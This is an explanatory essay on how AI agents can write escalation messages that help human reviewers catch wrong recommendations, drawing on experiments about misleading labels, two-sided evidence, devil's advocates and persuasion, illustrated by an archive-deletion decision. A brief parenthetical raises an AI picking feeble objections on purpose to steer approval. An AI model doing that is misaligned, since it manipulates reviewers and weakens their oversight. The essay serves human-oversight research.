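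Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, tested how much one such label can influence a diagnosis. They asked 156 medical students to examine a mannequin that breathed, had a pulse and answered questions through a speaker. The simulated patient was having a heart attack, and every student could get the same answers to the same questions. The only difference was whether the patient began by saying that his family doctor had sent him in because of an emergency, a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung).

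When the family doctor gave no diagnosis, 92% of the students recognised the heart attack, and 94% did when the doctor gave the correct one. Only 27% recognised it when given the wrong diagnosis, although that group had an extra minute, and 60% repeated the embolism as their own conclusion. A wrong diagnosis also misled experienced people, but less often. In a second experiment with 44 physicians, 95% got the diagnosis right when they were given none, and 65% did when they were given the wrong one.

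Students who accepted the incorrect diagnosis of embolism knew as much about heart attacks as those who didn't, but they asked few questions that could have exposed the mistake. They typically asked only one question about the symptoms or risk factors of an embolism. Even students given the correct label were less thorough, asking a median of five questions compared with seven for students given no label.

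Automation bias cannot be the explanation, since the advice came from a family doctor and reached the students second-hand. This makes the result more worrying for escalation messages, because a reader who has learned to distrust AI could still pick up its conclusion as these students did, merely by hearing it before looking at the case. The experiment was limited to one disease and one wrong label, and the label came from the patient instead of a formal handover. The unaided groups also did so well that a correct label had little room to help, so the experiment is better evidence of the harm wrong labels do than of the benefit of correct ones.

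A routine test gave the physicians some protection. Of the 23 who heard the wrong diagnosis, 21 either recognised the heart attack or ordered a full electrocardiogram, a heart tracing that would probably have revealed it. Physicians order that test for chest pain almost regardless of what they suspect. The equivalent in the storage example is a rule that nobody deletes company records without checking for a lawsuit, however sensible the deletion looks.

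In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) found that a run of correct suggestions did not make junior doctors more inclined to accept wrong ones. The 38 doctors judged suggested diagnoses for eight written cases. Half saw four correct suggestions and then four wrong ones, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. But an agent may be right hundreds of times before it makes a serious mistake, and a study this small and short provides little evidence about the effect of such a long record.

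Kshatri proposes handing over the doubt together with the label. Instead of "anxiety", for example, the emergency doctor would write that the symptoms resemble panic but the heart is still racing, and that nobody has fully excluded a clot or a rhythm problem. These wordings are one doctor's untested proposals, but they show where to look for labels in other messages. In the storage message, "old log archives" contains such a label. The archives are old, but the word also suggests that nobody needs them, which the agent does not know. The agent could instead write "log archives that we may have to keep for a lawsuit".

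## Experiments that show people evidence for and against

The medical students who heard a wrong diagnosis asked few of the questions that could have shown it was wrong. An AI could supply some of the missing evidence by presenting the case for other answers as well as for its own. Researchers have tried this in several experiments, mostly with paid volunteers online. It usually makes people overrule the AI more often, but only sometimes makes them better at choosing when to do so.

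Researchers began showing people evidence for and against an AI's recommendation because ordinary explanations had disappointed them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people who can see an AI's reasons notice when those reasons are bad. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Earlier studies had favoured explanations, but their AIs were much more accurate than their users, so anything that made people agree with the AI more raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in a review or a short written argument for a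 logic question.

The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence figure alone and 88% with an explanation added. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews were easy to spot, and the researchers suspect that participants learned to rely on it less.

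Another group saw evidence for both sides. If the AI called a review positive, one colour marked the words that supported this and another marked the words against it. In a pilot study, this helped people catch errors, but they did worse with it than with the one-sided version when the AI was right. In the main study, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the second side only when the AI's confidence was below its median. In each set of 50 reviews, the low-confidence half contained seven of the AI's eight errors, so the appearance of a counterargument was a strong warning. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was still right on 18 of those 25 reviews, so readers had to work out which recommendations to overrule, and the extra highlighting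 evidently did not help them enough.

### A fact-checking test of both sides

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared one-sided and two-sided explanations more directly. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. Other volunteers had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

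The experiment had five groups of 16 people. The first saw only the claims. The second also read the ten most relevant passages that a search program had found in Wikipedia. The third read a one-sided explanation by GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, which gave a verdict and argued for it. These verdicts were right 78% of the time. The fourth read two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, with no verdict. The fifth read both the passages and the one-sided explanation.

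People with no help were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those who read the passages and 74% for those who read the one-sided explanation. Reading the explanation took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. The researchers then separated the claims where GPT-3.5's one-sided explanation gave the right verdict from those where it gave the wrong one.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | d′ |
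|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

Si and colleagues did not calculate d′, the measure of discrimination. The d′ values in the last column were calculated by applying the earlier formula to their averages. Any answer that differed from GPT-3.5's verdict was counted as an overrule, even in groups that never saw the verdict.

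Showing both sides raised accuracy by 21 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the AI was right. Both changes were statistically significant. People overruled the AI more often, but d′, which measures how well they told wrong verdicts from right ones, barely changed. Two-sided explanations also did not significantly beat the plain passages on either kind of claim. The passages had a somewhat higher d′, but with 16 people in a group, that could easily be due to chance.

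The results are more encouraging in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, a 2026 study of tools for judging whether an AI's output is true. They suggest that showing people a case for and against may reduce overreliance, though not eliminate it. Si's results agree, but a designer also has to account for the underreliance that comes with showing both sides.

The two-sided group was shown an opposing argument but not the verdict, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. This limits its use for designing escalation messages, most of which would keep the recommendation.

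Participants' accounts help explain why the second argument did so little for discrimination. About 42% of the accounts from the two-sided group described choosing the stronger argument. Another 27% described both arguments reaching the same conclusion, because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the side it was given. In arguing against the Neptune claim, it counted proposed missions as visits and treated 14 moons as contradicting "more than 13". Errors like these help a reader, but the model could also make a false claim sound well supported. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. He ranked fifth, but the supporting argument repeated that he was third and credited Wikipedia.

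Nobody can detect an invented fact like that by comparing how well two paragraphs are argued. Stronger models probably make fewer obvious blunders, which would remove some of the clues that Si's participants used. If a model can write equally convincing arguments for both sides, two-sided explanations may not help the reader decide between them.

### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller argued in 2023 that AI systems should stop recommending an answer and then defending it. He proposed "evaluative AI", which gives people evidence for and against each possible answer, or hypothesis, and leaves the choice to them. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) describes the intended process, in which the system narrows the options to the most likely hypotheses, the person decides which to examine and when, and the system supplies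 the evidence on both sides. In Miller's example, a doctor looking at a skin lesion would get a short list that might include melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, with the signs for and against each.

Miller based the design on research into how people make decisions. They tend to narrow the options by intuition and then look for the pros and cons of those that remain. A recommendation interrupts this by fixing attention on one option. Evaluative AI takes more effort, so Miller intended it for decisions that are fairly rare and have medium or high stakes. The storage example fits that description, and an evaluative message about it might read:

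> **Delete the archives tonight**
> For: This frees enough space to keep orders running.
> Against: Deletion is permanent, and a lawsuit may require us to keep the archives.
>
> **Keep the archives**
> For: We lose nothing that a court might ask for.
> Against: The disk fills in about nine hours, and orders stop.

Without a recommendation to approve, the reader has to compare the options. But a reader who knows less than the agent also loses the agent's opinion, which may well be right.

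Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the approach on house prices. They gave 302 people six facts about each of 12 houses, such as its age and location, and asked whether its price was low, medium or high. The AI was wrong about half of the houses. To measure the evidence, the researchers used a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a fact x, it is

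$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. In an invented example, 80% of high-priced houses have air conditioning but only 40% of the others do. Finding air conditioning then gives "high" a weight of log 2, or about 0.69. If the three price ranges are equally common, the AI favours the one with the highest total weight.

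One group saw the AI's recommended price range and the weights for that range only. A second group saw the same weights but did not see the recommendation or know which range the weights referred to. The third group, the evaluative group, saw the weights for all three ranges and no recommendation. In the two groups without a recommendation, overreliance means giving the same answer as the AI when the AI was wrong.

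| What people saw | Overreliance | Underreliance | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.28 |
| Evidence for one unnamed range | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.11 |
| Evidence for all three ranges | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.61 |

Discrimination did improve here, by the same kind of calculation from published averages. Compared with the group that got a recommendation, the evaluative group agreed with the AI about 21 fewer times per hundred when it was wrong and about seven fewer times per hundred when it was right. Their probability estimates were also significantly more accurate, and they took no longer. In the middle row, hiding the recommendation alone reduced overreliance just as much, but people also rejected far more correct answers, perhaps because they could not tell what the evidence supported.

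In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their choices. Those in the evaluative group referred to the evidence more often, and some noticed when two price ranges had almost equal support. Seeing these near-ties may account for much of the benefit, since the group given a recommendation could not see how close the other ranges had come. In Bansal's study, all AI-assisted participants saw a confidence figure, and a second explanation added no significant benefit beyond that figure.

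The weights also differ from GPT-3.5's paired arguments because they are calculated from past sales. So a range with little support looks weak, whereas a language model can write a confident paragraph for either side.

The calculation can still mislead people. For one house, all the evidence supported "medium" and every participant chose it, but the right answer was "high". Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. Showing both sides helps only if the evidence includes the fact that matters. The storage agent could easily produce deceptive evidence, since a list of facts about file ages and disk space would favour deletion even if a court had ordered the company to keep the archives.

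### A test that found no gain

Kornowicz's own experiment was less encouraging. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, given 20 characteristics such as age, education and health. He paid larger bonuses for better estimates. The table gives their Brier scores, which average the squared errors of the estimates. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

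| What people saw | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 |
| No AI help | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence for and against | 0.201 |
| Evidence for and against, behind buttons | 0.230 |

The differences were not statistically significant, so the ranking means little, and the experiment gives no sign that evaluative AI helped. Kornowicz did not report separate results for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, so we can't tell from his published averages whether people got better or worse at telling the two apart. The scores are also noisy because each person made only four estimates.

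The last group came closest to Miller's proposal, because its members chose when to open the evidence. Of these 91 people, 57 opened both sides every time. The other 34 skipped at least some of the evidence, although they had only four people to assess. People who do see the evidence may still use it superficially. When describing afterwards how they had decided, 92% of the people without AI help mentioned a particular characteristic, compared with 55% of the group with the buttons.

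The task may also have given the evidence little chance to help, because the evidence sorted characteristics that participants could already see into reasons for and against a high income. A good escalation message can tell readers something new, such as that a lawsuit might cover the archives. But of the groups in this experiment, the one that got a recommendation with evidence for and against came closest to receiving such a message, and it did almost exactly as well as people with no AI.

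### Doctors who compared the AI's view with their own

In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed an AI to predict cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from videos of infants. The developers had expected doctors to want technical explanations. When the AI gave one infant a risk of 1%, a specialist who was slightly worried about the child asked instead to see what the model had analyzed.

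The team therefore added a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch of video. Clinicians could find the stretches that had raised the AI's estimate, watch them again and judge for themselves. In one infant's video they noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs.

The AI's assessment differed seriously from the clinicians' for only one of the nine infants. It estimated the risk at 76%, while they thought the risk was low. The specialist's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, which did not go very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of the disorder, but they decided to monitor the infant more closely.

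Sporsem and colleagues interpret this as evaluative AI, though the label fits loosely because the system gave a prediction without setting out evidence for and against it. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether the specialist was right to hold to her view or whether discrimination improved. It does show experts using a disagreement as a reason to look again. They were well placed to do so because the team was allowed to reveal the AI's prediction only after they had decided on further treatment.

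### Checkable sources and visible contradictions

The clinicians could inspect the infant's video without relying on the AI's account of it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler kind of evidence that people can check themselves, links to sources. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from an AI. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both an explanation and links.

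An explanation without links raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Links without an explanation raised agreement with right answers to 73% and cut agreement with wrong ones to 68%. With links, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ rose from about −0.33 to 0.15), and their threshold for overruling hardly changed. The first d′ is negative because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation to the links made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, and d′ stayed about the same, at 0.10.

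Of the 308 participants, 189 did not click on any links. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. This may be because more careful people are more likely to click. All the links in the experiment led to real, relevant pages. Broken or irrelevant links could do harm by making a wrong answer look well researched.

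Kim and colleagues also looked at the effect of contradictions, which appeared in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so it is unclear whether contradictions would have made people distrust right answers too. With only three examples, differences between the questions may also explain some of the gap. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about having a model polish an escalation message before it is sent, since polishing could hide a contradiction that the reader needed to see.

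In a later experiment, *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on each of eight claims or "do more research". The evidence was easier to reach this time, with two documents that the AI had used one click away in the same window. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

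Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they told right verdicts from wrong ones) of about 1.0. One group read why the AI had reached its verdict. Another read which parts of the evidence raised or lowered the AI's certainty, which is close to a two-sided explanation. A third got only the verdict and a certainty score. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and all three groups had a d′ of about 1.0.

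The researchers think that access to the documents made up for the differences between explanations. This is plausible, since people with no explanation opened all the documents more often (83%, against 55% and 57% in the other groups). But everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much that access improved discrimination. Asking for more research also had no penalty in the experiment, whereas in the storage example it would use up some of the nine hours.

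Explanations alone can sometimes help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered LSAT questions with recommendations from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who also read explanations written by a language model accepted 89.2% of the right recommendations and recovered from 47.5% of the wrong ones. Both figures were higher than for people who saw the recommendation alone, or with its probability or an expert's explanation. This conflicts with Bansal's result on the same kind of question, possibly because the explanations differed in quality. A logic question also contains everything needed to check an argument about it, unlike the storage decision or most claims about baseball managers.

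### When two-sided evidence helped

The two experiments in which two-sided evidence clearly reduced overreliance, Si's and Le's, both withheld the recommendation. In Bansal's and Kornowicz's experiments, people saw a recommendation along with evidence on both sides, and overall performance did not improve significantly. Bansal's and Kornowicz's results are more relevant to escalation messages, which nearly always recommend something. Adding a paragraph of counterarguments beneath a recommendation is therefore an unproven remedy, although neither experiment tested a counterargument that told readers something new.

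The AI was also wrong far more often in these experiments than a company would tolerate, which affects whether more overruling is worthwhile. In Si's experiment, two-sided explanations led people to correct 21 more of every 100 wrong verdicts and to reject 14 more of every 100 right ones. If accepting a wrong verdict and rejecting a right one were equally harmful, and those rates held elsewhere, two-sided explanations would do more good than harm only when the AI was wrong more than 40% of the time. If accepting a wrong verdict were ten times as harmful, that threshold would fall to about 6%. An irreversible deletion might therefore justify two-sided evidence, but a routine request to restart a program would not.

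The better results for discrimination came when readers could see how strong each side was, as with Le's weights, or could check the evidence themselves, as with Kim's links. For the storage message, a link to the company's list of records under legal hold would probably help more than another sentence about a possible lawsuit. Showing the relevant entry in the message itself would be better still, because few people clicked on Kim's links.

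## Writing the strongest case against the recommendation

In an escalation message, the case against the recommendation can tell the reader something new, because the agent knows what it has and hasn't checked and the reader usually doesn't. Here are two versions for the storage example.

> **Weak:** Deleting data always carries some risk, and old logs occasionally turn out to be useful.

> **Strong:** Deleting the archives makes sense only if nobody needs them, and I have not confirmed that. I chose them by age and size. The legal team has a list of records we must keep for lawsuits, and I cannot open it. If the archives are on that list, we would be destroying evidence that nobody can restore. Halted orders can resume as soon as we free some space.

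The weak version is true of every deletion, so it gives the reader no reason to treat this one differently. The strong version gives a reason to doubt the premise the recommendation depends on, that nobody needs the archives. An objection can be specific without casting doubt on that premise. For example, the agent might warn that the deletion will slow the database for an hour, but a reader who believed this would still delete the archives.

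A strong case also rests on facts that the reader can check. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. An AI called RiskComp gave a prediction, and in most groups a language model raised objections. The researchers had left Black defendants with few prior crimes out of RiskComp's training data, and its predictions were right for only 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment. One group received the right question, "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?", but had no way to answer it because the group's practice cases included no such defendants. If the language model had been given information about the gap in the training data and had mentioned it, the group would have had something to act on.

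Finally, a strong case could change the mind of someone who already favours the recommendation. In the storage example, that might be a sales manager who dreads a night without orders and would dismiss the point that old logs are occasionally useful. The last sentence of the strong version is meant for that manager, because it compares the loss they fear with a permanent one.

Persuasiveness is not enough, though. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that counterarguments from a language model could reverse people's judgements about trolley dilemmas, which have no correct answer. People changed their minds more often when they were unsure or found the dilemma hard. Readers of escalation messages are often in that position, so a fluent objection could talk them out of a right recommendation. The objection should therefore be only as forceful as the facts allow.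 If the agent has looked and found nothing serious, it should write "the strongest objection I found is minor" and name it. (An AI might also choose feeble objections on purpose, which is a problem for training.)

### Considering the opposite

The psychological basis for including a case against the recommendation comes largely from *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984). Lord and colleagues thought that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested this on 150 people in two experiments. One was about new evidence on capital punishment, where people tend to accept studies that support their side and find fault with the rest. The other was about impressions of someone's personality, which people tend to test by looking for confirmation.

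In two experiments, researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They led others to consider the opposite possibility, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made it more noticeable. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did in both experiments. Most people presumably think they are already being fair, so the appeal gives them nothing new to do. If so, writing "Please review this carefully" in an escalation message is a poor substitute for giving the case against the recommendation.

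A recommendation may also act as an anchor, a starting point that pulls later judgements towards it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less influenced by a suggested value after listing arguments against it. Their explanation is that an anchor brings to mind the facts that fit it, and looking for counterarguments reminds people of the rest.

These experts produced the counterarguments themselves, but the reader of an escalation message is given them. Han and Martelaro (2026) compared two similar situations in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*. They asked 45 design students to redesign a website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, one group reflected without guidance, a second followed written steps for finding conflicts between the people affected, and a third received objections from an AI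 agent. Each objection named someone affected and challenged a particular part of the draft.

Students in both guided groups reconsidered more and made more improvements than those who only reflected. Those with the agent also generated and discarded more ideas than those with the written steps. So ready-made objections seem able to provoke real thought, at least when they are this specific. But a redesign has no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether objections help people reject what they should.

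An escalation message could state the case against its recommendation and then add a question: "If the legal team told you tomorrow that these logs were evidence, what would you wish you had checked tonight?"

### How an objection can help the recommendation

Suppose the agent mentions the lawsuit like this:

> A lawsuit could require us to keep the archives, but this is unlikely because they are old.

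The message now looks balanced, but it may win more approvals than one that never mentioned a lawsuit. Persuasion researchers call a message two-sided if it also mentions the opposing view. Mike Allen's *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages* (1991) found that two-sided messages persuade more than one-sided ones if they refute the objection, but less if they leave it unanswered. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) had found the same ranking in an experiment with 17 messages.

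In the storage message, a reader worried about lawsuits would see that the agent had considered them and might not look further. The agent dismisses the risk because the logs are old, but lawsuits are usually about past events, so the logs' age hardly makes them less likely to be evidence.

Daniel O'Keefe's larger 1999 meta-analysis found a similar pattern except in consumer advertising, where leaving an objection unanswered did not reliably make a message less persuasive. This may be because people expect advertisers to hide drawbacks, so an advertiser who admits one gains credibility. Readers who expect an AI to sell its recommendation might react the same way, so an unanswered objection may not make them more willing to overrule it.

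These effects are also small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies, including O'Keefe's own. They expressed each effect as a correlation, r, where 0 means the choice makes no difference, and calculated a prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall. The table shows four choices that matter for escalation messages.

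| Choice | Average r | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided instead of one-sided | −0.002 | −0.277 to 0.273 |
| Adding "but you are free to refuse" | 0.175 | −0.008 to 0.346 |
| Strong arguments instead of weak ones | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
| More evidence instead of less | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |

The first average is close to zero partly because it combines answered and unanswered objections, which have opposite effects, but separating them does not reveal a large effect. Unanswered objections made messages less persuasive by a small but statistically significant amount. None of the averages that O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated for a single condition, such as this one, was below −0.049. A correlation of that size is a shift of about a tenth of the ordinary spread in people's responses.

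In the earlier table, readers of message C overruled 40 of 100 wrong recommendations and 27 of 900 right ones. If an unanswered objection lowered their threshold for overruling by a tenth of a standard deviation, they would overrule about 44 wrong recommendations and 34 right ones. That change would be worthwhile when a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, but it would not make up for a bad message.

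The wide prediction interval is another reason for caution. In a new setting, a two-sided message could easily be more or less persuasive than a one-sided one, and by much more than the average suggests. A company would have to test its own messages to find out which is more persuasive and by how much.

The amount of evidence has a larger and more dependable effect. If an agent lists five facts in favour of deletion and one vague worry against it, that imbalance will probably influence the decision more than a rebuttal of the worry would. Telling people that they are free to refuse tends to make them comply (second row of the table), so a courteous "the decision is yours" may add to the pressure to approve.

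All this research measures whether people were persuaded, not whether they should have been. In signal detection terms, it measures where readers set their threshold for accepting a recommendation. An objection improves discrimination, their ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones, only if it contains information about the particular case.

### Answering the objection, leaving it or weighing it

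The AI should answer an objection when it has a fact that settles it. If the legal team confirmed this afternoon that no lawsuit covers the archives, withholding that confirmation to preserve the objection would lead people to overrule a correct recommendation. The legal objection is no longer the strongest case against the recommendation, so the AI should report the confirmation and present the next-strongest objection.

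The AI should not answer an objection with reasoning alone, such as the claim that old logs are unlikely to matter. A workable rule is that any rebuttal must point to a source the reader can open, and that the objection stands if there is no such source.

Leaving an objection standing has a cost of its own. The reader can't tell whether the agent considers it grave or a formality, and may wonder why the agent still recommends deletion. The agent can deal with this by adding how much weight it gives the objection and why:

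> I cannot answer this objection. I still recommend deletion because I am guessing that few logs ever matter in a lawsuit, but I know nothing about these logs in particular.

The reader can compare the guess with the stakes. Suppose that destroying evidence would be ten times as bad as halting orders, and that the only choice is between deleting the archives and letting orders stop. Let p be the probability that a lawsuit covers the archives. Deleting them is better only if

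$$10p < 1 - p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < \tfrac{1}{11}$$

So a chance of about 9% is enough to make the recommendation wrong, and a guess about logs in general hardly shows that the chance is lower. If the AI wrote only "I consider this a minor risk," the reader couldn't see that. It would be rebutting the objection without giving an argument, and might reassure people as much as if it had given one.

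Stating how much weight an objection deserves, and why, seems the best choice for permanent actions, but this view is based on reasoning rather than direct evidence. The persuasion studies compared answered objections with unanswered ones, and neither type included a statement of how seriously to take the objection.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

An AI that recommends deletion and then argues against it resembles a devil's advocate, someone a group assigns to argue against its preferred option. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that this technique works and describes two experiments on it in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

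In the first, people sat at computers in groups of four and discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive. All of them favoured a low sum. The messages they saw from the rest of the group came from a script. In some groups, one member appeared to argue sincerely for a high sum. In others, that member made identical arguments after the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter went on to think about both sides of the case, while those who faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their original position.

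*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested three versions of the devil's advocate role on a management problem. The group either did not know what the advocate really thought, knew that the advocate disagreed with the assigned arguments, or knew that the advocate agreed with them. Results did not differ between the three versions. Only sincere dissent led people to think of more and better solutions, although the dissenter used the same words as the devil's advocates. Nemeth suspects that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because there is no point in trying to change that person's mind.

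If readers react to an AI in the same way, a section headed "Devil's advocate" could prompt them to rehearse their reasons for approving. "Why this recommendation may be wrong" would be a safer heading, provided that what follows is a doubt that really bears on the agent's recommendation. Chiang and colleagues suggest that a language model told to play devil's advocate can offer genuine opposing views. This is hard to accept, because a model that objects on instruction is doing what Nemeth's role-players did. It does spare a human colleague the unpopularity of the job. (Giving the objection to a second AI is another possibility.)

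Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether people made the right decision. The dissenters were apparently human, so the experiments don't show whether readers would regard an AI as sincere.

If someone on the legal team has objected to the deletion, though, the message should pass on the objection under that person's name, with their permission. Presenting it as the AI's own could backfire. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), junior members of a group privately sent their disagreements to an AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The juniors took part more, but felt less safe about speaking up and less satisfied.

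### Language models as devil's advocates

Chiang's experiment is the closest to an escalation message, because the language model, GPT-3.5, could object to another AI's recommendation. The experiment involved 350 people in 120 groups. The model argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's initial view. It either posted three short objections at the start or joined the discussion. When it joined the discussion to argue against RiskComp, it challenged people only when their reasoning agreed with RiskComp's prediction.

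Only that last version significantly improved accuracy over groups with no devil's advocate, and it only just reached significance, with a gain of 0.135 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). None of the four versions significantly reduced reliance on wrong predictions. Posting three objections to RiskComp at the start, the version closest to a written case against the recommendation, seemed, if anything, to make groups follow its correct predictions more often. This could be chance, or people may have answered the objections among themselves and come away reassured.

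GPT-3.5's objections were often poor. People ignored the model when it repeated itself, and one person wrote "Let the devil dance by its own". They made fun of it when it kept raising information that nobody had. A current model would probably repeat itself less, but it still could not supply facts it did not have.

GPT-5 had a much larger effect in a later experiment. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member held some facts that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. In two thirds of the groups, the model, which did not know the right answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when people agreed too quickly. With the model's help, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the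 right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

The summaries and prompts may account for much of that improvement, since Córdova and colleagues did not test the devil's advocate separately. Their study also had no AI recommendation to overrule. But when the model addressed the whole group, members revealed more of their private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7. An objection may be most useful when somebody nearby has the missing fact, as the legal team does in the storage example.

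Objections take time. Groups in which the model joined the discussion to argue against RiskComp wrote about 200 more words than groups with no devil's advocate. In an older experiment with 25 groups, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found that a devil's advocate led to better assumptions in a planning task, but that groups with one took longer than groups whose critic also proposed a different plan (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*).

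The effect on satisfaction is less clear. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 12 groups an AI that questioned the majority view about every eight messages. Satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89 out of 7, and mental workload did not increase significantly. The tasks had no correct answer, so people may have been happier with decisions that were no better.

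In Chiang's experiment, by contrast, the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than groups with no devil's advocate did (3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4). *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) cites similar results for other designs that force people to think, where users gave the lowest ratings to the versions that most reduced overreliance. A company that chose its escalation messages by user ratings could therefore discard the most effective ones.

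## Stating the uncertainties that could change the decision

An agent should report an uncertainty only if the answer could change which option is best. In the storage decision, it could list dozens of unknowns, including whether a lawsuit covers the archives, whether the disk will fill in eight hours or ten, and how many orders will arrive overnight. Listing them all would make it easy to miss the lawsuit question, which could change the decision. Decision theory offers a way to work out how much each answer is worth.

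### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected cost of deciding now minus the expected cost of deciding after learning the answer. In symbols,

$$\text{VoI} = \min_a \mathbb{E}[C(a)] - \mathbb{E}_y\big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[C(a) \mid y]\big]$$

where C(a) is the cost of option a, and y is the answer. The first term is the expected cost of the option that looks cheapest today. The second takes each possible answer in turn, picks the cheapest option given that answer, and averages the results.

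Suppose the company could buy extra storage for $6,000. If the archives are under a legal hold (an order to preserve records for a lawsuit), deleting them would cost $400,000. Deletion is then cheaper only if the chance of a hold is below 6,000/400,000, or 1.5%. The agent estimates the chance at 1%. The threshold in the previous section was 9% because it assumed that the only alternative was to let orders stop, which costs far more than extra storage.

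| | Cost if there is a hold (1%) | Cost if there is no hold (99%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | $400,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Buy storage now | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Ask the lawyers, then choose | $6,000 | $0 | $60 |

If the company doesn't ask, its best option is to delete the archives, at an expected cost of $4,000. Asking the lawyers first cuts that to $60, so their answer is worth up to $3,940, much more than a phone call costs. Asking is worthwhile even if the lawyers are slow or make mistakes. If they had an even chance of answering in time, asking would be worth half as much, $1,970. If they always answered but missed one hold in ten, it would be worth $3,546.

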